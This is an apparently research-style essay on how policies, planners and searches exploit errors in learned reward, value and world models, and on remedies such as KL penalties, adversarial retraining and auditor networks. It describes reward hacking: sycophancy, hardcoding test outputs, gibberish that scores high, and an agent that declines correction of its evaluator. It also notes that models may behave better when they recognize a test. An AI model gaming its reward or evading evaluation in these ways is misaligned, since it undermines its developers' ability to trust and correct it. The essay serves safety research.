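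A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference model's possible answers by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. This directly limits each answer's probability to at most $1/q$ times its probability under the reference model. If the reference model writes a disastrous answer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% writes it at most once in 10 million, even if the reward model gives it an infinite score. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely.

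Kwa and colleagues studied almost the same procedure, which chooses at random among answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the reference model. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, quality keeps rising. A quantilizer also inherits any harm that the reference model commonly does, and it can't find a good answer that the reference model practically never writes. This makes it a poor fit for the case Gleave worried about, in which developers want a policy to do much better than its starting point.

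### Keeping and dropping the penalty in 2025 and 2026

Much recent training uses GRPO, which changes how the penalty works. As Zhang and colleagues explain, GRPO penalizes each token for its own drift and averages these penalties over the length of the answer. Because it also rescales the scores within each group of answers, the thresholds for $\beta$ above don't apply to it directly.

Several teams that train models to reason have dropped the penalty altogether. ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed it in 2025 from DAPO, their variant of GRPO, because a model that is learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from its starting point. Mistral, a French AI company, left it out when training its Magistral models the same year because it judged that the penalty wasn't worth the computing resources needed to run a second copy of the model. Both teams mainly rewarded answers that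 a program could check. DeepSeek used a loose penalty for R1-Zero for similar reasons.

Researchers who train against learned reward models still often keep the KL penalty, as Huang and colleagues did in their 2026 dialogue runs. Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to find nonsense text, set it to zero.

Dropping the KL penalty is riskier when one training run mixes checkable and learned rewards, or when a developer applies a recipe designed for mathematics to a task that a language model grades. Without the penalty, nothing discourages the policy from producing a long string of gibberish.

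## Can retraining on its failures repair a learned objective?

The KL penalty keeps a policy away from its reward model's errors but doesn't fix them. Developers can also try to fix the errors by finding answers that the reward model scores wrongly and training it on them. The idea that a reward model has to keep learning while a policy trains against it goes back to two early experiments on video games.

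### Updating the reward model during training

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips throughout training, so the reward model kept learning alongside the agent. To test whether the timing mattered, they also trained agents on a reward model that had learned only from comparisons collected at the start. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, this produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies were extremely long. Players score only when their opponent misses, so prolonging a rally earns them no points.

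A beginner loses nearly every rally, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing points than winning them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Anyone watching the long rallies could have rated them poorly, which would have given the reward model the information it lacked.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games using human comparisons and demonstrations instead of the game scores. In seven of the games, these agents beat agents that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two they played better than humans. The paper also found that the true game score collapsed when an agent trained against a reward model that had stopped updating, which is the Atari result that Leike and colleagues reproduced.

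These failures were easy to see because each game has a built-in score. There is no such score for a language model's advice, so developers may not notice that a reward model has stopped tracking quality until people look at the answers.

### The retraining loop

Comparing a policy's latest answers corrects an error only after the policy has started to exploit it. Adversarial retraining looks for errors in advance, as developers of image classifiers do with altered photographs. It repeats four steps:

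1. Search for answers that the current reward model scores wrongly.
2. Get a trustworthy judgment of those answers.
3. Add them to the training data with the corrected judgment, and train the reward model again.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

The second step is expensive if people do it. Most recent methods replace people with something cheaper, and the quality of the repair depends on the replacement's reliability.

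Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model, as in their Adv-RM attack. They keep only the attacker's answers that the target model scores well and that the two models disagree on far more than they do on ordinary answers. They pair each of these, as the losing answer, with a winning answer from the starting policy that the target scores above average. In each round, they add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

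Nobody checks the new pairs, so if the attacker is wrong as often as human judges found the attacks on public reward models to be, up to a fifth of the pairs may teach the reward model something false or pointless.

REFORM, the method in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), builds an answer one token at a time. At each step it takes the most probable next tokens according to a policy trained on human preferences, and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. Because the policy was trained on those preferences, the result should be a good answer with a bad score, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making that has some words in capitals. To get bad answers with good scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same preferences with winners and losers swapped, and picks tokens that raise the score.

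They do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicts best, because earlier research suggested that these pairs influence it most. They keep the new answers that reverse the reward model's ranking, add them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrain. Google's Gemini judges whether the new answers still count as good or bad. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), the revised version of the paper, adds GPT-4 as a second judge in case Gemini is biased.

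After each policy update, Huang and colleagues' method takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores in each group and trains the reward model to prefer the first, with no separate search or outside judgment. If nonsense has the highest score, this step teaches the model to prefer it. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations as it processes the answer. This new input could correct the error, because the activations tend to be more similar for two answers that people judge the same way. Training changes only a small added module and the final scoring layer, so the reward model can keep learning throughout the run with little extra computation.

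### What retraining improved

Two rounds of Adv-RM retraining, with a few thousand automatically labeled pairs, stopped an attacker that had succeeded on nearly every prompt. This result is more encouraging than Gleave's worry that every adversarial input might need its own correction. However, Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker can miss an answer that every model overrates.

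They also trained policies against the retrained reward models. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the answers to 128 held-out prompts. With Adv-RM, training kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic test, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality any policy reached. So Adv-RM gives developers much more room for error if they can't tell when to stop training, but little benefit if they already know.

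The Nemotron model is a questionable judge here because it is one of the models Adv-RM had already attacked successfully. It was also the gold reward in the synthetic test.

The whole procedure took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Most of the extra time went to training the attacker twice. About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policies, and larger amounts made them worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the examples being too similar. A third round of retraining brought almost no further improvement.

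REFORM reduced accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes. Gemini rated the answers of policies trained or selected with the REFORM model as slightly less harmful than those from the original reward model.

Huang and colleagues updated their reward model during training, and its accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. The Llama policy trained with GRPO had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 35.6% when the reward model was updated and 29.5% when it stayed fixed.

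A control run shows that training a reward model on its own scores can do harm. Huang and colleagues updated the scoring layer in the same way but left out the policy's activations. The win rate rose slightly on dialogue, to 32.0%, but fell on summarization from 75.2% to 67.0%, while the full method raised it to 81.0%. The activations therefore seem to supply real information. But they report no deliberate attack on the updated model, so the experiment shows that training improved, not that the model has fewer adversarial inputs.

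### Retraining the reward model or adding a detector

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model as it is and trains a second network, the Auditor, to recognize answers that exploit it. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations just before the final score, which may contain information that the score loses. Meanwhile, a policy called the Hacker trains against the reward model. It receives a higher reward for answers that the Auditor classifies as genuine, and a KL penalty keeps its text plausible.

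When this contest ends, developers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R_\theta(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A(x,y)$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ controls how harshly it treats doubtful answers. In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with high scores, the reward model gave the two groups almost the same average, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first average keeps about 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps about 4%. The formula assumes positive scores, because multiplying a score of −5 by a number near zero would raise it.

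The genuine answers in this test came from the same pool as the Auditor's positive training examples, which may inflate the result. Comparing policies trained in different ways is more informative. Beigi and colleagues included Adv-RM and a reward model they had retrained on the Hacker's answers, so that the Auditor was the main difference. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

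| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy rate | Average length of summaries, in tokens | Cheating on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

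The sycophancy test measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. GPT-4 labeled which programs cheated, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's, and the policy trained with the Auditor had the highest win rate.

All three problems are closer to systematic biases than to adversarial inputs. This may explain why Adv-RM did worse, since it relies on disagreement between reward models.

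Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". Their comparison doesn't establish this, because they retrained the reward model only once, on the Hacker's answers, before training the policy. The full loop would search for new failures and retrain again. The Auditor is also frozen during the final stage, so the gated reward is a fixed learned objective too. They argue that the Auditor can withstand ordinary training because it learned against an opponent that was trying to evade it. They report no test in which a new Hacker attacks the finished Auditor, which would be the most direct check.

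### Attacks left out of training

A repaired model should resist attackers that its developers didn't use. Bukharin and colleagues tested their retrained models mainly with Adv-RM itself, although their policy training was also a milder test.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on changes that differ from its own attack. A Llama model rewrote test answers by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, these changes reduced the REFORM model's accuracy less than the original model's, though the REFORM model did slightly worse on capitalized words. Every reward model was tested on the same rewrites, so this is a weaker test than an attack that adapts to the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness, and say their search may never cover every failure.

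Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran a harder test. They studied search engines' ranking models as well as reward models, because an attack on either succeeds when a worse text outscores a better one. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, they took answers that people had rejected and edited them until the model scored them above the preferred answer. The search tried up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all. They found that smaller searches made models look more robust than they were.

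The attacks used three kinds of edits. The first changed characters and words at random, for example by deleting or swapping them. The second used the reward model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace. The third replaced words with others that a language model considered plausible in context. A separate test measured how often a preferred answer's score rose after an unrelated sentence was inserted into it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

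| Training of the reward model | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| With random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| With gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training included random edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small disturbances to the model's numerical representation of the text. It didn't include plausible word swaps, and these still succeeded 97.0% of the time, although the attacker needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. These figures may overstate the danger, because nobody checked whether the edited answers were still worse than the preferred ones, and a plausible word swap can sometimes correct a mistake.

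Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the model's weakness to them. The model could learn a simple rule, that an unrelated sentence practically never improves an answer, and apply it to sentences it hadn't seen. No equally simple rule covers the ways a fluent answer can be worse than it looks.

The Auditor also transferred best between similar problems. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it ranked a genuine answer above an exploitative one, where guessing gives 50%. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 75% to 77%. Transfer between either of these problems and cheating on programming tests was weaker, at 55% to 62%. Exploits can spread further than the ability to detect them. A Hacker trained only on programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

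Partial protection can still be useful, because ordinary policy training searches for a reward model's errors less effectively than these attacks do. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models with and without the combined training. A determined attacker could still fool the more robust reward model most of the time, but policies trained against it drifted less from the reference model, and their answers were preferred slightly more often. Gemini 3 Flash, judging answers to 1,774 prompts, preferred theirs in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policies' in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

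### Nonsense strings

None of these papers reports a dedicated test of a retrained reward model on meaningless text, such as the scrambled tokens Zhang and colleagues used. The gradient-guided swaps come closest because they can replace words with arbitrary tokens, but they start from a readable answer and stop as soon as the altered answer outscores the preferred one. Adv-RM can also produce gibberish, but its attacker starts as a fluent policy and may never reach the strings that scrambling can produce.

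Gibberish could be the easiest failure to repair, because labeling it takes no human judgment. A developer can generate millions of meaningless strings and label them all as bad. The training data would have to include high-scoring strings found by a search, because random strings would teach the reward model little. The one that Zhang and colleagues attacked already gave them low scores. The developer could then repeat the scramble attack on the retrained model. If the attacker quickly found new nonsense with high scores, the model would have learned only to reject particular strings. If a much longer search found none, the model would probably have learned something more general about meaningless text.

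## What happens when planners search against learned values

Developers can repair a reward model between training runs, before anyone relies on the policy, but an agent that plans with a learned value model uses that model every time it acts, so an error in the model can directly change what the agent does. Turner and his critics used thought experiments to argue about whether such an agent would exploit errors in its own value model. Experiments with simulated robots, designed proteins and language-model verifiers test part of that dispute. In each, a program searches for whatever a learned model rates highest, and researchers can check how good the result really is.

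### Learning from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of actions and their results and can't try anything itself. This is useful where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Many methods learn a Q-function, a value model in which $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step from $s$ to a next state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

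$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The record supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but it doesn't supply $a'$. The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those that nobody took. For those actions the network's value is a guess that no recorded result corrects, and the maximum favors guesses that are too high. The update then copies the overestimate into $Q(s,a)$, and later updates pass it back to earlier states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the maximization "dangerous offline" for this reason.

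*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that even errors in value estimates that average zero become overestimates once the algorithm takes a maximum, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 too high on average. If every step of a long task adds an overestimate of that size and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the predicted value of the first action is about 150 too high.

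*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) explains that an agent that can act in its environment can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying the action and getting a lower reward than it predicted. An offline agent can't do this. The explanation is close to Greenblatt's argument for fresh feedback.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another test, an agent trained on an expert's data soon began taking actions the expert hadn't taken, because it overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019)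 reports agents whose true returns were negative while even the logarithms of their predicted values were large and positive, and more data didn't close the gap.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured how large the overestimates were in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two Q-networks on Hopper data from a medium-skill policy and used the lower of the two predictions, but the predicted value was still 26 trillion too high. With 20 networks it was 885,000 too high, since all the networks can be wrong at once far from the data.

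Their remedy changes how the Q-function learns. One version minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is the ordinary update, and the first is a penalty of strength $\alpha$. The logarithm in the penalty is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behavior recorded in $D$. If the recorded action has a value of 10 and an unseen one has a value of 20, the penalty is about 10 before it is multiplied by $\alpha$. If the unseen action's value falls to 10, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Training therefore pushes down high values that the data don't support. On the same Hopper data, the resulting prediction was 7.5 too low, which is a much safer mistake than predicting too high.

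The table compares the trained agents' performance on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores about 100. The middle column shows results for soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose only protection against overestimates is to use the lower of two networks' predictions.

| Data | Imitating the data | Maximizing learned values | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, middling policy | 29.0 | 0.8 | 58.0 |
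| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 0.7 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 10.1 | 5.6 | 110.5 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", random actions | 2.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |

Maximizing learned values ruined the agent's performance even when the data came from an expert it could have copied. But maximization worked well on the cheetah with data from random actions, probably because those actions cover more of what the robot can do. Maximization is therefore not always harmful, and the harm depends heavily on the data.

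Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the search by having a generative model propose actions similar to those in the data and the Q-function pick the best of them. This is nearly the design that Turner's defender proposed for a planner. The method learned successfully from fixed data, but similar methods can still fail. BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues tested, scored 47.6 on medium-quality Hopper data but 4.0 on a mixture of medium-quality and expert data, where plain imitation scored 111.9.

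Overestimation is still an active research problem. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) notes that nothing constrains the Q-function outside the range of recorded actions, so a rise in its value along a single action dimension can lead to a bad choice. Amodei and colleagues raised the same concern in 2016. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce overestimation by computing the target from actions whose values are less uncertain.

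### Designing proteins against a learned predictor

Engineers can also fit a model to past experiments, then change a design step by step to raise the model's prediction of how well it will work. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) write in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that this search can easily find a design that "fools" the model, because valid designs occupy a small part of a very large space.

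Designs optimized against a learned model can fail in the laboratory. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* describes networks trained on variants of GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. All the training variants were close to the natural protein. The researchers used the networks to design five new variants at increasing distances from it, then produced them. The nearest dissolved properly, but the more distant ones were insoluble.

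Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, repeated the exercise with several kinds of network and thousands of designs. Simple networks were best at designing improved proteins similar to those in the training data. Convolutional networks could design proteins very different from the original that still folded but no longer functioned. They had apparently learned something about what makes a protein fold, but much less about what makes a distant variant bind. The different kinds of network also made very different predictions from the same data, which helps a developer who wants to use one network to check another.

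*A Survey of Deep Learning Methods in Protein Bioinformatics* (2025) reports that a large proportion of protein structures that look stable in computer tests don't fold when made. This is weaker evidence about the effect of optimization, since predictions can also be wrong about designs that nobody optimized. Separating that effect from ordinary prediction error would require comparing optimized and unoptimized designs that are equally far from the training data.

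Trabucco and colleagues adapt conservative training to design. During training, they start from known designs and take 50 steps in the direction that raises the model's prediction. They then train the model to lower its predictions for the designs this search finds and raise them for the known ones. Unlike adversarial retraining of reward models, this doesn't require evaluating the new designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where the model was trained not to overestimate. The method outperformed the others tested on four of seven tasks, which included designing proteins, robot shapes and superconducting materials.

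One proof shows that a model trained with a penalty that lowers its predictions for unusual designs doesn't overestimate designs close to the data, but the proof doesn't cover a search that goes much further from the data. The penalty also lowers predictions for unusual designs that would have worked, and if it is too strong, the search can't leave the known designs at all.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

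A planner can also exploit errors in its *world model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of searching for plans in a simulated maze. Following the world model's gradient produced plans whose predicted results kept improving but which did not bring the agent closer to its goal. The cross-entropy method samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best few, samples new ones near those, and repeats. Its plans showed practically no gap between predicted and actual results.

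Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show that sampling isn't safe in general. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and carried out its current plan after every round. On Wall, a task where the agent has to get through a door into another room, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds and 39% after 30. When they doubled the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%. The predicted distance to the goal shrank throughout.

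They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. One of those six used the same maze as Agrawal and colleagues, and there the final plan solved every problem that an earlier plan had solved, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

Most of the trouble on Wall came from one mistake in the training data. The pictures showed the agent moving twice as far as the stored coordinates indicated, so the model underestimated how far each action would move it. This bias was modest, but search turned it into failed plans. When Tian and colleagues corrected the coordinates and continued training the model, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%. Comparing the pictures with the coordinates would have revealed the systematic error, but ordinary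 validation tests hadn't.

The world model's predictions were little help in identifying which plans would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of failing plans from successful ones, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of the other measures computed from the predictions scored 0.63. This is a problem for Turner's idea that a capable agent would steer away from plans that mislead it, since an agent that relied only on these predictions couldn't reliably tell which plans those were.

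Tian and colleagues found a warning elsewhere. They trained a small network on real data to work out, from two consecutive states, the sum of the actions between them. They then compared this sum with the actions in the plan. If $\hat c$ is the predicted distance to the goal, $r$ is the size of the mismatch and $\lambda$ is its weight, the planner now minimizes $\hat c + \lambda r$. It prefers a good plan to a misleading one when

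$$\lambda\big(r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}\big) > \hat c_{\text{good}} - \hat c_{\text{bad}}$$

so the mismatch has to outweigh the bad plan's false advantage. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model. It brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost good plans, and with one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

Replanning also helped. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, carries out the plan, and then makes a new one from wherever the agent ended up. Even without the extra check, 88% of attempts had succeeded after the second plan. As with RLHF, limited optimization and frequent feedback made a flawed model usable, provided the first mistake was reversible.

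Agrawal and colleagues tried retraining on the planner's own mistakes, which is closer still to Greenblatt's proposal. They ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator, added the true results to the training data and retrained, but the planner didn't improve. Fresh data evidently isn't always enough when the search can follow the model's gradient. Training on small, deliberately harmful changes to states and actions worked much better, and the planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

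### Searching for a proof with a verifier

Language models can search in a similar way. The model writes several versions of the next step in a mathematical solution, a learned verifier scores them, and the program continues only from the best. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares this with writing many complete solutions, measuring how often at least one solution was correct. The table shows the guided search's lead, in percentage points, for one kind of verifier.

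| Competition problems | 1 solution each | 32 solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, after training only on easier ones | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The guided search helped when there was only one attempt and hurt when there were many. It did the most harm on hard and unfamiliar problems, where people would most want help. In 77% to 89% of its failures, the search had found a step that could lead to the right answer, but the verifier had discarded it. Generating more versions of each step did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

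The comparison favors simple sampling, because someone still has to recognize the correct solution among the 32. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters. The verifier's mistakes involved ordinary wrong steps, not gibberish. The result is good evidence that an imperfect verifier limits what search can achieve, but not that the search found adversarial inputs.

### Does the agent have to maximize?

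All these systems search explicitly for a high score. Both sides of the dispute over Turner's view thought that this kind of design needed robust values. The experiments show that the danger is real for such designs, but that it varies a lot among them.

A policy that answers directly does not search when it acts, but it can still learn the same errors. In Fujimoto's Hopper tests, training adjusted a separate network to produce whichever action the Q-function rated highest. That network then acted without comparing actions, but it failed because training had already maximized the learned values. The imitating agents in Kumar's comparison never maximized learned values and avoided this failure, but could do little better than their data.

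A planner can also find a new error in its learned values on its first day of use, and giving it more time to search may make this more likely.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 fit neither description well. They evaluate their own plans by writing out possible approaches, judging them and picking one. But no rule makes them choose the plan they rate highest, and they usually compare only a few. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on problems whose answers a program could check, which rewarded comparisons that led to correct answers, whether or not the model had rated its own plan highly. This suggests that such a model is closer to someone who uses judgment to get a task done than to someone who wants a high rating. Developers can still make the whole system an explicit maximizer by adding best-of-n selection or a verifier, even if the model inside it isn't one.

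How a model uses its judgment may also matter. On Wall, tripling the number of candidates in each round made no significant difference, while doubling the number of rounds lowered success. If this carries over to language models, which nobody has shown, comparing ten separate drafts would be safer than repeatedly revising one until the model judges it perfect.

Behavior alone often doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a score or repeating a habit that training rewarded. A model that hardcodes the expected outputs of a programming test may be doing either.

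### An experiment that would separate the two

The test needs an evaluator that researchers can edit and an agent that has some other source of information about its goal. Suppose an assistant plans trips and uses a learned scoring tool to compare its drafts. The researchers alter the tool to give the top score to any itinerary with a 20-minute flight connection, which most travelers would miss. Before the change, they find that the assistant proposes such an itinerary once in 1,000 drafts.

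| What the researchers do | Agent that uses evaluations | Agent that seeks high ones |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the error secret | Picks a bad itinerary about as often as its drafts happen to contain one | Writes more and more such drafts as it learns what scores well |
| Show it records of travelers who missed these connections | Stops picking them | Keeps picking them |
| Offer to correct the tool at no cost | Accepts | Declines, if it expects lower scores |

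An agent of the first kind would pick a bad itinerary about 1% of the time when comparing ten drafts and about 10% of the time when comparing 100. If an agent comparing ten drafts picked a bad one 40% of the time, something would be steering its drafts toward the error. That could be a habit left over from training, so the second row is more important. The second row also deals with the "liemond" problem, because an agent that can't tell that an itinerary is bad will choose it whatever its goal is.

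This test wouldn't work on the planners in the experiments above, because the score was their only information about the goal. It could work on language models, with some precautions. Researchers should present the travel records as ordinary facts, without telling the model to avoid short connections, since it may simply follow that instruction. They should also hide the test among normal work, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

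Whether the agent uses the score as evidence about the trip or cares about the score itself may be a matter of degree. Researchers could test this by raising the false score in steps, from slightly above a good itinerary's score to far above it, while the agent can see the records. If its choices never change, it is using the score as evidence. If it switches to the itinerary with the false score, the score at which it switches measures how much it cares about the score itself.
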